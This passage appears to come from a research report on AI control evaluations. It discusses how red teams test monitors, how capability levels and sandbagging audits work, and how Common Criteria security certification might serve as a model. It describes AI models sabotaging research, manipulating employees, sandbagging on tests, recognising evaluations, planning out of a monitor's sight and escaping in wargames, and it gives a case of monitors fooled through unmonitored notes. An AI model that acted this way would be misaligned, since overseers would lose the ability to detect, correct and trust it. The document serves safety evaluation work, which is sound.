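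Sabotage of research is harder to detect and measure than sabotage of code. DeepMind's threat models, as the external reviewers list them, separate the two, and also separate both from sabotage of decisions. A tester can run a program and often show that it does something it shouldn't. A research agent could do harm by recommending the less promising of two experiments, but an honest agent might make the same recommendation by mistake, so the monitor and the evaluators both have less evidence to judge by. In the leak example, evaluators can plant dummy secrets and see whether any get out. To count successful sabotage of research, they would first have to agree on what good research would have looked like, so the measured success rate would be a matter of opinion even before anyone extrapolated from it.

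An AI might persuade an employee without sending any message that looks suspicious on its own. Dassanayake and colleagues note that control work had concentrated on attacks through code, and argue that an attempt to steer an employee can look exactly like helpful advice. The attempt can also build up over many conversations. A monitor that scores one action at a time could do well on code and miss this kind of persuasion.

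Results can shift substantially even between two kinds of computer work. In *Simulated Control Evaluations*, Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026) used attacks in one control test bed, BashArena, to predict how well safeguards would work in another, LinuxArena, which stood in for a real deployment. In both, an AI agent does a legitimate main task while secretly attempting a harmful side task. They measured safety as the probability that a monitor catches the attacker before an attack succeeds unnoticed. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of attacks, 5% succeed unnoticed, and 35% fail unnoticed. The attacker can try again after an unnoticed failure, so safety is 60/(60 + 5), or about 92%.

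Safety predictions from 1,000 attacks in BashArena were off by 10.1 percentage points in LinuxArena (root mean squared error over five monitors, with the alarm set to flag 5% of honest work). If the model keeps attacking until it is caught or succeeds, a developer who wants a leak probability of at most 1% needs 99% safety on this measure, so an error of 10 points would be ten times the leak probability allowed. Errors may be smaller for safeguards already near 99%, but the developer would have to show that.

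Safety varied even more within LinuxArena, with a standard deviation of 20.2 points across categories of side task. A scheming model would have a strong incentive to wait for the category where the safeguards are weakest, so the headline result for a domain that covers several categories should probably be the worst one.

### When employees are part of the test

The manipulation safety case shows how much a new type of task can add to the list of conditions. Dassanayake and colleagues use the usual control evaluation procedure, but the model now causes harm through an employee who gives it access or acts on its behalf. The test therefore needs people or substitutes for them.

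This requires the stand-ins for employees to be at least as easy to manipulate as the company's most susceptible employee, a condition with no equivalent in the leak example. A group of ordinary volunteers will rarely meet it. If 200 volunteers are drawn from the same population as a company's 5,000 staff, the chance that the most susceptible of all 5,200 people is a volunteer is 200/5,200, or about 4%. The volunteers may also be more guarded than on an ordinary working day, because they know they are in a study.

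Dassanayake and colleagues accept that evaluators may be unable, for ethical reasons, to test blackmail, bribery or coercion on human participants, and suggest that another AI system play the employee. The evaluators would then need evidence that this AI gives in at least as readily as a frightened person would. The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiments. In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues knew of no test in which a model used manipulation to pursue a misaligned goal such as disabling oversight.

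The people row of the operating domain must therefore be filled in once the agent gives advice. It should record who works with the agent, what they can authorise and what training they have had. Khlaaf's taxonomy already includes users and human overseers. In a manipulation case, the model might also try to manipulate the reviewer who is supposed to stop it.

### Showing that test tasks represent real work

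A developer could begin by measuring how closely the test tasks resemble real ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On both of its measures of text similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The real requests came from ordinary users, so the gap does not show that the prompts are unlike real attacks. Similar wording is also weak evidence that two tasks are alike, because two requests to fix a login page may read almost the same even if only one gives the agent access to customers' passwords.

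Test tasks taken from the deployment itself are better, but running a deliberately hostile agent on live systems is unsafe, and a full working copy of a company's systems may be too expensive to build. Olmo and colleagues instead have a language model simulate the computer, so the hostile agent's commands never run. For each command, the model writes the response that the real system would probably have given, using a record of an honest agent doing the same main task and read-only access to the code.

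With tasks from LinuxArena, the simulation predicted safety to within 3.6 points, compared with 10.1 for the separate test bed. It did better than the test bed even with a sample less than 5% of the size of the deployment's task set. Simulating the deployment's tasks, even imperfectly, was therefore more informative than testing faithfully on different tasks. This is the strongest evidence so far that a control result depends on the tasks used to measure it.

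On average, simulated attacks succeeded 25.4% of the time and real ones 25.5%, but this close match hides errors in opposite directions that cancelled out. The typical error for an individual pair of main task and side task was 19.2 percentage points. Five of the 92 side tasks accounted for about half of the total squared error. Anyone who uses such a simulation to set a boundary should look for the few tasks with the largest errors, because those errors could conceal an opportunity for an attacker.

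The test tasks and the "deployment" tasks also came from the same pool, so the test tasks were representative by design. A company's future work will not come from the pool it used for testing. Soto points out that even a developer who runs the evaluation on a clone of its production code has to make up the inputs, which will probably differ from the real ones. Olmo and colleagues add that the simulator has to be trustworthy, because a hostile one could help the attacker by hiding successful attacks. They don't yet know how to get reliable results in that case.

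Forecasts offer another check. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) simulated a model's use before release to estimate how often it would misbehave, then compared the estimates with the rates in production. The estimates were informative, and better than forecasts based on production data selected to be adversarial. Simulations that started from public chat records also worked to some extent, which would let outsiders make such forecasts without a company's private logs.

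A control evaluation can use only part of this method. Williams and colleagues predicted how often a model would misbehave of its own accord, and production data later showed the actual rate. A developer hopes never to collect such data on a hostile model's attacks. But the developer can check everything except the attack against real use: the mix of tasks, the tools the agent calls, the length of its sessions, and how often the monitor raises a false alarm. If these drift, there is less reason to think the evaluation represents the deployment, even if no attack has taken place. Evaluators could also hold back one category of tasks, predict its result from the others, and then run it. If the prediction were far off, the category would need its own evaluation before being included in the declared domain.

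### Synthetic attacks and live monitoring

Two AI companies already publish figures that depend on this kind of resemblance. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, looks at how companies check on the agents they use internally. Separate AI monitors read records of the agents' actions and flag anything suspicious for human reviewers to examine. To test the monitors, OpenAI and Anthropic write synthetic attacks, which are records of harmful actions a misaligned AI might take, and see whether the monitors flag them.

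GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring works from what the companies have published. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged record before a person sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every record that employees had independently flagged, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

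The missing stages can greatly change the result. Suppose monitors cover 90% of the agents' activity and flag 90% of the attacks in it. Later filters pass on 70% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what reaches them. The company would act on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 of all attacks, or about 45%, but could publish a detection rate of 90%. GovAI asks companies to report each stage, including the fraction of activity they monitor, as well as the delay between an attack and its detection.

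The delay matters because this monitoring is offline, which means the review happens after the agent has acted. The company could discover a leak of secrets this way but not prevent one. Offline monitoring alone therefore can't support Korbak's 1% claim, and anyone reporting a control result should state whether the safeguards act before or after the harm.

GovAI's last recommendation is that synthetic attacks should resemble real ones, since the detection rates mean little otherwise. This is harder than the other four because nobody has a stock of real attacks by a competent hostile model to compare the synthetic ones with. The real misbehaviour that employees have caught includes only what people notice, while synthetic attacks can include things people would miss, as long as their designers can imagine them. It would be sensible to use both and report separate figures for each, though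 neither figure would show how well the monitoring handles a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

### What the authors doubt

Korbak and Clymer both acknowledge the argument's weak points. Asked about models with uneven abilities, Korbak said that missing a single effective attack strategy is enough to cause trouble, so the red team's search has to be nearly exhaustive. He also expects that evaluators will eventually have to stop treating an evaluation as a set of independent tasks, because a capable model could choose when to attack over the whole deployment.

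Clymer doesn't think experiments can settle every question in a control evaluation, and he expects safety cases to contain a fair amount of judgement. He used to think that testing safeguards against a red team would produce a reliable bound on risk, but he changed his mind after working through the details. Somebody has to choose the test tasks, decide how far the red team may modify the model, and estimate risk from the red team's success rate. He writes that the tasks may even be useless if models would act over periods too long to simulate. Soto would give many of these decisions to an impartial arbiter, who would consult outside experts and be separate from both the red team and the people who design the safeguards.

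A declared domain can make the judgements behind a control result visible, though it can't make the result objective if so much rests on them. It can record, for instance, that somebody decided to treat all software work as one category. A reviewer can challenge that decision much more easily than a result reported only as 0.4%.

Clymer doubts that safety cases will ever work well as a system of regulation. He still spends much of his time on them because he has found no better way to make progress on evaluating safety. Writing one showed him where control was weaker than he had assumed and which safeguards deserved more attention. He thinks that most safety engineers have better things to do, but that every leading AI company and relevant government institution should have at least one person who works through the details of safety cases or collaborates closely with someone who does. He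 thinks control looks robust mainly because the models of early 2025 were such poor programmers, and he expects much less certainty once AI systems match the best human talent and work far faster.

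## Matching the red team to the model as capability grows

The control safety case for the leak example assumes that the model attacks no better than the red team, but it sets no measured ceiling on the model's skill. A developer could try to do without one by always testing against the strongest attacker it can assemble. If the safeguards hold against expert saboteurs who know every detail of them, the exact skill of a weaker model hardly matters. The objection to this approach is that it is expensive.

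### What the strongest attacker costs

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each action that the monitor flags. Safeguards good enough to stop a clumsy attacker might flag 50 actions a day, which would take about four hours to review. Safeguards that would also stop an expert might flag 500, which would take more than 40 hours, nearly all of it spent on honest actions. The evaluation itself also takes researchers' hours and delays the schedule. Soto thinks developers can spare these least, so he would hand as much of the red team's work as possible to outsiders. A developer who finds all this too burdensome may skip the evaluation altogether, which would be worse than running a milder one.

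Lighter safeguards are worthwhile only if the developer has judged the model's skill correctly. Suppose they save $2 million a year and a leak would cost $1 billion. The savings outweigh the risk if lighter safeguards raise the yearly chance of a leak by less than 0.2 percentage points. A developer who is 95% sure of its judgement breaks even if being wrong would add 4 percentage points to that chance. If it is only 80% sure, it breaks even at 1 point. The case for matching the red team to the model therefore depends on how well developers can judge what a model can do.

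### Control levels as declared limits

*How to evaluate control measures for LLM agents?* (Korbak et al., 2025) sets out the matching approach using five fictional models, each more capable than the last, and five corresponding control levels. Each control level is a declared limit. A result obtained under its rules for the red team applies only to models up to that level.

AI developers already publish capability levels that guide their own decisions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it is good enough at learning about its surroundings and evading basic oversight that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. From then on, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from sensitive internal uses. Two higher levels concern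 AI research. The first applies once a model has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with its historical rate, and the second once a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. At these levels, Google also requires a safety case.

Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each of the higher levels, so that a model does not reach that level unnoticed between assessments. A later version of a model gets a new full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. A declared limit needs all of these: a boundary, an early warning and a rule on when to reassess. Google's early warning is flexible, though, because Google may move an alert threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the level. Google's levels also determine which safeguards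 and reviews apply, but unlike a security certificate, they do not specify how strong an attacker the safeguards must withstand.

Levels for a control evaluation would have to fix that. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of scheming reasoning by how easily an overseer could detect them. A model with visible scheming reasoning writes its plans where a monitor can read them. With obfuscated reasoning it disguises the plans it writes, and with hidden reasoning it plans without writing anything a monitor sees. The paper does not turn these forms into control levels, but a developer could do so roughly as follows, adding one level below them and one above.

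| Level | What the model can do | What the red team may do | What would end the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can't work out that deceiving its overseers would serve a goal | Tell the model to do harm, without helping it plan | The model passes a test of scheming reasoning |
| 2 | Schemes, but only in writing that a monitor can read | Have the model attack, with all planning in the monitor's view | The model disguises its reasoning in tests |
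| 3 | Disguises its written reasoning | Disguise the planning too | The model solves hard planning tasks without writing anything down |
| 4 | Plans without writing anything down | Prepare the whole attack in advance, out of the monitor's sight | The model finds attacks that the red team missed and could not have devised |
| 5 | Finds attacks that people can neither devise nor recognise | No red team is strong enough | A control evaluation gives no bound here |

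The model's abilities determine what the red team is allowed to do. If the real model would have to write its plan where the monitor can read it, the red team must do the same. A result obtained under that rule is valid only for models with that weakness.

An exercise at Anthropic shows how much such a rule can matter. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, spent several weeks inside the company playing an AI model trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but did the planning in private notes that the monitors didn't cover. Had they covered those notes, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR also concluded that the most capable models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could not carry out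 long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so it judged that fooling the monitors would be very hard for the models of early 2026.

The same monitors would have failed under level 4 rules and might well have passed under level 2 rules, so a developer who published either result without naming the level would mislead readers.

### Whether the red team is really stronger

Every level up to the fourth depends on the assumption that the red team, within its rules, attacks at least as well as the model would. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show this, and they are unsure whether the assumption can hold for sufficiently capable systems. They list four reasons why it was plausible in 2024.

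The red team can try again after a failed attack, while a model that fails will usually get caught, provided somebody notices the failure. As the paper acknowledges, some control measures replace a suspicious piece of work without anyone investigating it, so a model could fail many times without being caught. A large deployment also gives many copies of the model a chance to attack, although a copy can't learn from the others' failures if it doesn't know about them.

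The red team also has knowledge that the model lacks, such as the company's security procedures. But an agent that works on the company's code may come across documents that describe them. The developer can protect the red team's advantage by keeping details of the safeguards out of the agent's reach and by stopping copies of the agent from sharing what they learn. Balesni and colleagues recommend both measures.

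The next advantage is extra affordances, and the paper gives a search engine as an example. This advantage is already gone in the leak example, because the agent has internet access.

Finally, the red team can widen its search for attacks by using weaker AI systems that the developer trusts. These systems are by definition less capable than the model, and the developer can't trust a helper that is equally capable. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous ability in a test from one that holds back effort on safety work, such as security review. Red teaming is also safety work, and a hostile helper could leave its best attack off the list it gives the red team. The people checking that list would have no complete list to compare it with.

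All four advantages help the red team the way an extra rook helps a chess player, who can then beat a somewhat better opponent but will still lose to a much better one. Nobody knows how large the red team's combined advantage is, and it does not grow as models improve. It therefore gives good reason to trust a red team that is roughly as skilled as the model, but little reason once the model is far ahead.

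A strong red team also needs an incentive to find flaws. Finding a flaw delays a product's release, so a team that hopes for an early release has a reason to stop looking. Balesni and colleagues suggest tying the team's pay to the size of the flaws it finds, keeping that pay independent of the developer's success, and including outsiders such as government institutes.

### Measuring a gap in skill

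Chess also has a way of measuring how far apart two players are. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied its Elo ratings to AI systems that oversee other AI systems. If a guard has rating G and an attacker has rating A, the guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((A − G)/400))

A guard with the same rating as the attacker wins half the time. A guard 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%.

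Engels and colleagues had language models play both guard and attacker in four oversight games and rated each model separately in each role. They compared these ratings with the models' general skill, measured by Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able to play at all, then rise with general skill, and level off once the model plays perfectly. After checking this pattern on a simple counting game, they used the fitted lines for the four oversight games to estimate how often a guard would succeed against an attacker 400 points above it in general skill.

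| Game | What the attacker tries to do | What the guard does | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Stay undetected among five villagers while eliminating them | Villagers discuss and vote someone out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win a judge over to an assigned answer | The judge picks the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful fault in a short program | Inspects the program | 10.0% |
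| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company within five simulated months | Tries to prevent the escape | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right half the time, so the debate result is barely better than chance. In the other three games the guard fails about nine times out of ten, and Engels and colleagues expect success rates to fall further as the gap widens.

The percentages already include the benefit of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose skill at the game rises point for point with general skill, and the final attacker is 400 points ahead of the first guard in general skill but only equals it at the game. In a single step, the guard wins 50% of the time. With one model in between, the guard wins each of the two steps about 76% of the time, and both steps about 58% of the time. A third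 step lowers this to about 56%, because every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues used the best number of steps for each game, and oversight still mostly failed.

These results are not a forecast for a company running a control evaluation. The guards in these games had little except their own judgement, while a real developer can also restrict an agent's permissions and have people review its work. The attackers were role-playing on instruction, and people often found their backdoors obvious. In the coding game, stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no better at fooling the guard than those of weaker attackers, so the gain came mostly from better programming. The games show that the same gap in general skill can matter more in one task than in another, so a developer should set capability limits for each type of task instead of using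 a single score for the whole model.

The games also measure the gap between an overseer and an attacker, but a control safety case depends on the gap between the red team and the model. A developer could measure the second gap with the same arithmetic by running two sets of attacks on the same safeguards, one in which the model carries out the red team's plans and one in which it devises its own. If the red team's plans succeed 30% of the time and the model's own plans 10%, the red team is about 235 Elo points ahead. If the next model's own plans succeed 25% of the time, the lead falls to about 44 points. The developer could declare, for example, that its result holds while the lead is at least 100 points. Engels and colleagues name AI control as a setting for future work, but a measurement there would be of little use if the model did not try its hardest when devising its own attacks.

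### Models placed in too low a level

Levels give a hostile model a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform in tests, because a low score brings lighter safeguards. *Propensities Please* (2026) recreated this incentive by telling a model that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead its developers to modify it so that it could no longer pursue its goal, and that it should therefore secretly underperform. The paper counted a wrong answer as deliberate only if the same model had answered that question correctly under ordinary conditions and an AI judge, reading its reasoning, found that it had answered wrongly on purpose. A developer with a new model may have no ordinary result to compare with, and a model that underperforms everywhere looks like a weaker model.

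In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators can tell the difference. One team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless a password appeared in the question. It also prepared three honest models, some with odd habits such as piling up double negatives, to draw false accusations. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin would have got 2.5 right on average. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

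Training on a single correct example of the test task restored both sandbagging models to full strength, but training on examples of other tasks did not. Training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so an improvement does not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters for choosing a control level, because the developer needs to know what the model can do, not why its first score was low.

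These results may not carry over to a model that sandbags without having been trained to. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-trained models may be easier to restore. They tested variants of one underlying model on questions with clear right answers, which tests of sabotage often lack. Balesni and colleagues add that the training examples must come from somebody at least as capable as the model. Examples that show only one way of solving a problem may train the model out of a better one. If a model solves physics problems best by running simulations, for instance, examples worked out on paper could lower its score.

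A developer might argue instead that its model lacks the skill to sandbag. Balesni and colleagues point out that this argument is circular when the test measures that skill. A low score on a test of scheming reasoning may mean that the model cannot scheme, or that it schemes well enough to hide its ability.

To sandbag selectively, a model has to recognise when it is being tested, and current models often can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which from real use. They measured the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. Because the models were asked to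 make this judgement, the results don't show whether they would consider the question unprompted.

Some models show signs of recognizing tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal activity consistent with test recognition in about 26% of problems in one coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models' behaviour hardly changes when they say they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely in tests, even if they never mention being tested. Both can be true if a model's remarks about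 tests are a poor guide to whether it reacts to them. *A Calibrated Instrument* also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

Test recognition does more damage to the capability tests that decide which level's rules apply than to the control evaluation itself. In the control evaluation, the red team's stand-in model is instructed to attack, so it matters little whether it knows that the attack is an exercise, although a hostile model could still hold back. The obvious precaution is to place a model one level higher than its scores suggest, but this gives up part of the saving that made levels attractive.

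### Where the method breaks

The method can still work for a while after a model finds an attack the red team missed. Evaluators can have the model search for attacks, study what it finds, and test the safeguards against those attacks. This works as long as the model makes a real effort to find attacks and people can tell afterwards that an attack succeeded.

Once evaluators can no longer reliably tell when an attack has succeeded, the measured risk can fall while the real risk rises. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 of 100 test attacks and the evaluators recognise 15 of those successes. Its successor succeeds in 40, but so subtly that they recognise only 5. The measured success rate drops from 15% to 5% although the real rate has doubled, and the developer might relax its safeguards as a result.

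Control evaluations will stop being informative at different times for different harms. Evaluators can count leaked dummy secrets without understanding how the model got them out, so an evaluation could still be informative about leaks when it no longer is about research sabotage. A developer should declare the breakdown point for each harm separately.

The remedy for sandbagging fails at about the same stage, because nobody can then write training examples as good as the model's best work. This leaves the developer with no attacker to match the model and no reliable way to find out how strong the model is. The developer could still cut the agent off from the internet or from sensitive systems, but would need other support for the argument that the agent is safe with the access it keeps. That support might include evidence that the model has good intentions. In 2024 Balesni and colleagues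 thought such evidence could add to a safety case but not support one on its own, because there was little agreement on how to make a strong argument from it.

### Warning signs and the evidence of late 2026

A developer has to notice that human red teams will soon stop working before they do. The easiest warning sign to check is a jump in general capability. Google compares new versions of a model on general benchmarks and other characteristics to decide whether a fuller assessment is necessary. But a model could get much better at stealth without a matching jump in its general score.

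Balesni and colleagues propose comparing scores on dangerous-capability tests across a series of models. If larger models generally do better, a sudden drop or plateau may mean the latest one is underperforming on purpose. The comparison needs models that differ only in size and computing power, which commercial models seldom do. It could also miss a series of models that each underperformed a little more than the last, because their scores would still form a smooth curve.

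Two other signs relate more closely to what a developer claims at a control level. The first is a large improvement in how well the model does on hard tasks when it can't write out its reasoning, which METR has tested on four benchmarks. Such an improvement would indicate that the model is approaching the point where it can plan without a monitor seeing it. The second is a drop in how much better the red team's attacks are than the model's own, which is a direct measure of the capability gap.

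A sandbagging model could invalidate any of these tests by deliberately underperforming. Sandbagging is harder in ordinary work, because a model that does everything badly is useless and may be replaced. For its levels on AI research, Google may use its own record of how much AI has sped up that research as evidence, alongside tests. Records of ordinary work are good evidence of skill at programming or planning, but much weaker evidence of stealth, the skill that matters most for a control evaluation, because honest work rarely requires it.

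The evidence from early 2026 was fairly reassuring on this point. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling an adversary. Control is best suited to agents like these, which are good at programming but poor at sabotage. However, METR expected that within months it would become substantially more plausible for agents to run without their developer's knowledge in a way the developer would struggle to shut down.

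In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that by November the abilities of public models that bear on AI research were also getting harder to measure. For a declared capability limit, this is a bigger problem than the speed of progress. A developer can deal with fast progress by testing more often, but if the tests no longer distinguish one model from the next, more testing will not show whether a model has crossed the limit.

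In the same month, for example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR called this only "plausible" even though it had seen a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. An outside reader who had to decide whether a control result still applied would know far less.

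A developer in this position should treat a capability limit as crossed once it can no longer show that its model is below the limit. It could also give the result an expiry date based on how fast the red team's lead over the model is shrinking. If the red team leads by 235 Elo points, the result requires a lead of 100, and new versions of the model cut the lead by 50 points a month, the result expires in less than three months.

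## Security certificates that state the strength of the attacker

The main objection to borrowing the ODD for control evaluations is that a hostile model might deliberately look for the edge of its operating domain. Cars run into snow by chance, at a rate that can be predicted from weather records. A model trying to leak secrets could behave well in the conditions the evaluators tested, then attack in a condition they left out or after the evaluation has ended.

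An attacker can behave normally until it is certified and then strike. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, compares this to the "defeat devices" that made some cars meet the rules in tests and break them on the road. Suppose a certificate allows H unmonitored tasks, and an honest system earns it with probability c. If the attacker causes harm on a fraction v of tasks once it strikes, and ordinary accidents would cause harm on a fraction p, the attacker causes, on average, H × (v − p) × c extra harmful events. With 10,000 tasks, v at 1%, no accidents and c at 95%, that is 95 events. A stricter test does not lower this figure if honest systems still pass it just as often.

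Control evaluations avoid part of this problem because the red team's stand-in carries out attacks during the test, so the evaluators estimate v itself. If the control measures reduce v to 0.01%, the formula gives about one harmful event instead of 95. The measures also keep running after the test, whereas Singh assumes that nobody is checking by then.

The model can still look for conditions in which v is higher than the red team found. So the declared limits should be ones the developer enforces, such as permissions, not just descriptions of the agent's job. A certification scheme in computer security similarly limits what an attacker has, but not what the attacker does with it.

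### A claim against a stated attacker

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) are the main international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, and ISO/IEC 18045 sets out the evaluation method. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on his own work as an evaluator to explain how the scheme works. A government agency that buys a firewall can't inspect its internals, so an accredited laboratory inspects them and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. More than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificates. An evaluation takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

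The laboratory tests the product against a document called the security target, in which the vendor sets out its claims. For an imaginary office router, the security target might include:

- a threat: someone on the network tries to read traffic or change the settings;
- assumptions about the environment: the router sits in a locked room, and its administrators are competent and honest;
- an attacker: someone with "Enhanced-Basic" attack potential, the second-lowest of the scheme's grades.

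The certificate covers one version of the router in one configuration. If the office moves the router into an unlocked corridor, the certificate no longer supports any conclusion about it, even though the router is the same. The certificate's assumptions therefore limit where it applies, much as an ODD does for a driving system. The certificate also grades the attacker's strength, and the driving standards have no equivalent of that grade.

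### Scoring an attack

The official method, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), grades an attack by adding up points for what it requires. The table below gives two scores for an invented attack on a network device, one at certification and one after somebody has released a tool that automates most of the expert's work.

| Factor | Range of points | At certification | After the tool's release |
|---|---|---|---|
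| Time to find and exploit the weakness | 0 (a day or less) to 19 (over six months) | Two months: 7 | One week: 1 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few individuals) | Restricted documents: 3 | Restricted documents: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | Several days' access: 4 | Several days' access: 4 |
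| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several kinds made to order) | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **11** |

The total gives the attack's grade. If the attack works, that grade determines the highest level the product can still claim, on a scale from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

| Points | Grade of the attack | Highest level left if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
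| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

At certification, the device could qualify for AVA_VAN.4 despite the weakness. After the tool was released, it could qualify only for AVA_VAN.2, although the device itself had not changed.

The method's worked example is a terminal that asks for a code of at least four digits. Rules against repeated digits and simple sequences leave 5,026 possible four-digit codes. The terminal locks after too many failures, which limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so finding the right code takes about 42 hours on average. That time scores 1, and the other factors score 0 because a layman can carry out the attack with no inside knowledge or special equipment. The total of 1 is too low for the terminal to pass at any level.

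Evaluators have to consider any possible attack, whatever its method, and the grade sets only how much skill and effort to assume. The points are conventions. The Common Criteria method describes them as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them for a particular technology. It also notes that several weaknesses, each hard to exploit alone, may be easier to exploit together. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides by an industry group, lists multi-part attacks as "not really considered". A control evaluation would have to score the whole attack, since a model could assemble one from small steps over time.

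The laboratory can score only the attacks that somebody thinks of. ROCA, a flaw in the way some chips generated encryption keys, turned up in products certified to withstand attackers of high potential. Researchers also defeated a certified terminal for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside. Patel explains that the scheme can require a search for flaws but can't require that the search find an unknown one. Red teams in control evaluations have the same weakness, and a numerical grade could make their results look firmer than they are.

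### How a European certificate lapses

The EU's version of the scheme, the EUCC, has applied since February 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (European Commission, 2024) limits a certificate to five years unless a national authority approves a longer period. Several events can end it sooner or send it back for review.

The first is a newly discovered weakness. The certificate holder must watch for reports of weaknesses, analyse any that may affect the product and, where applicable, recalculate the attack potential. If an attacker of the stated grade could exploit the weakness, the holder proposes a fix and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no fix is possible, the body withdraws the certificate. The body can also suspend a certificate, normally for up to 42 days, and the holder must then tell buyers and stop advertising the product as certified.

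Changes to the product can also trigger a review. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines a major change as one that may adversely affect the assurance in the certificate. A major change requires a re-evaluation, while a minor one needs only a maintenance report. Several minor changes can together count as major. This rule is also useful for AI agents that are given new tools one at a time.

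In the last case, shown in the table above, the product stays the same and the attackers improve. The rules call for a re-assessment, in which the original laboratory reuses whatever results still apply and concentrates on the vulnerability analysis. The certification body then confirms, extends or withdraws the certificate, or replaces it with one of different scope. The rules do not specify how much the threat has to change before somebody must request a re-assessment.

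That gap matters more now that AI systems can carry out attacks. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper about a separate EU law on product security, argues that because of AI attackers, a certified product's defences are no longer stable. It cites a 2024 test in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities, while ordinary scanners exploited none. The agent had a description of each flaw, but later systems have also found flaws that nobody had reported. *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), a session at the certifiers' September conference, the ICCC, asked whether it still makes sense to certify products in the same way.

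A certificate can also stop applying without anyone noticing. An administrator might turn on an old setting for one customer, or a reboot might undo a secure one, so that the product is no longer in its certified configuration. Patel thinks the most valuable remedy would be a command that makes a device report whether it is still in that configuration. AI developers could check control measures the same way, by automatically comparing an agent's permissions, monitor and review staffing with those in the evaluation.

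### Windows 2000 and its well-behaved users

Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) reported that in October 2002 Microsoft announced a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000 at Evaluation Assurance Level 4. The levels ran from 1 to 7 and mainly reflected how thoroughly evaluators had examined a product. The strength of the security claim depended on a separate document, the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which listed the requirements Windows had to meet.

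The profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security", according to the extract in METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security*. It also covered a networked computer only if the entire network operated under the same constraints and a single management, according to the text quoted in TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005). By 2002 a great many Windows machines were connected to the internet and could hardly meet that condition.

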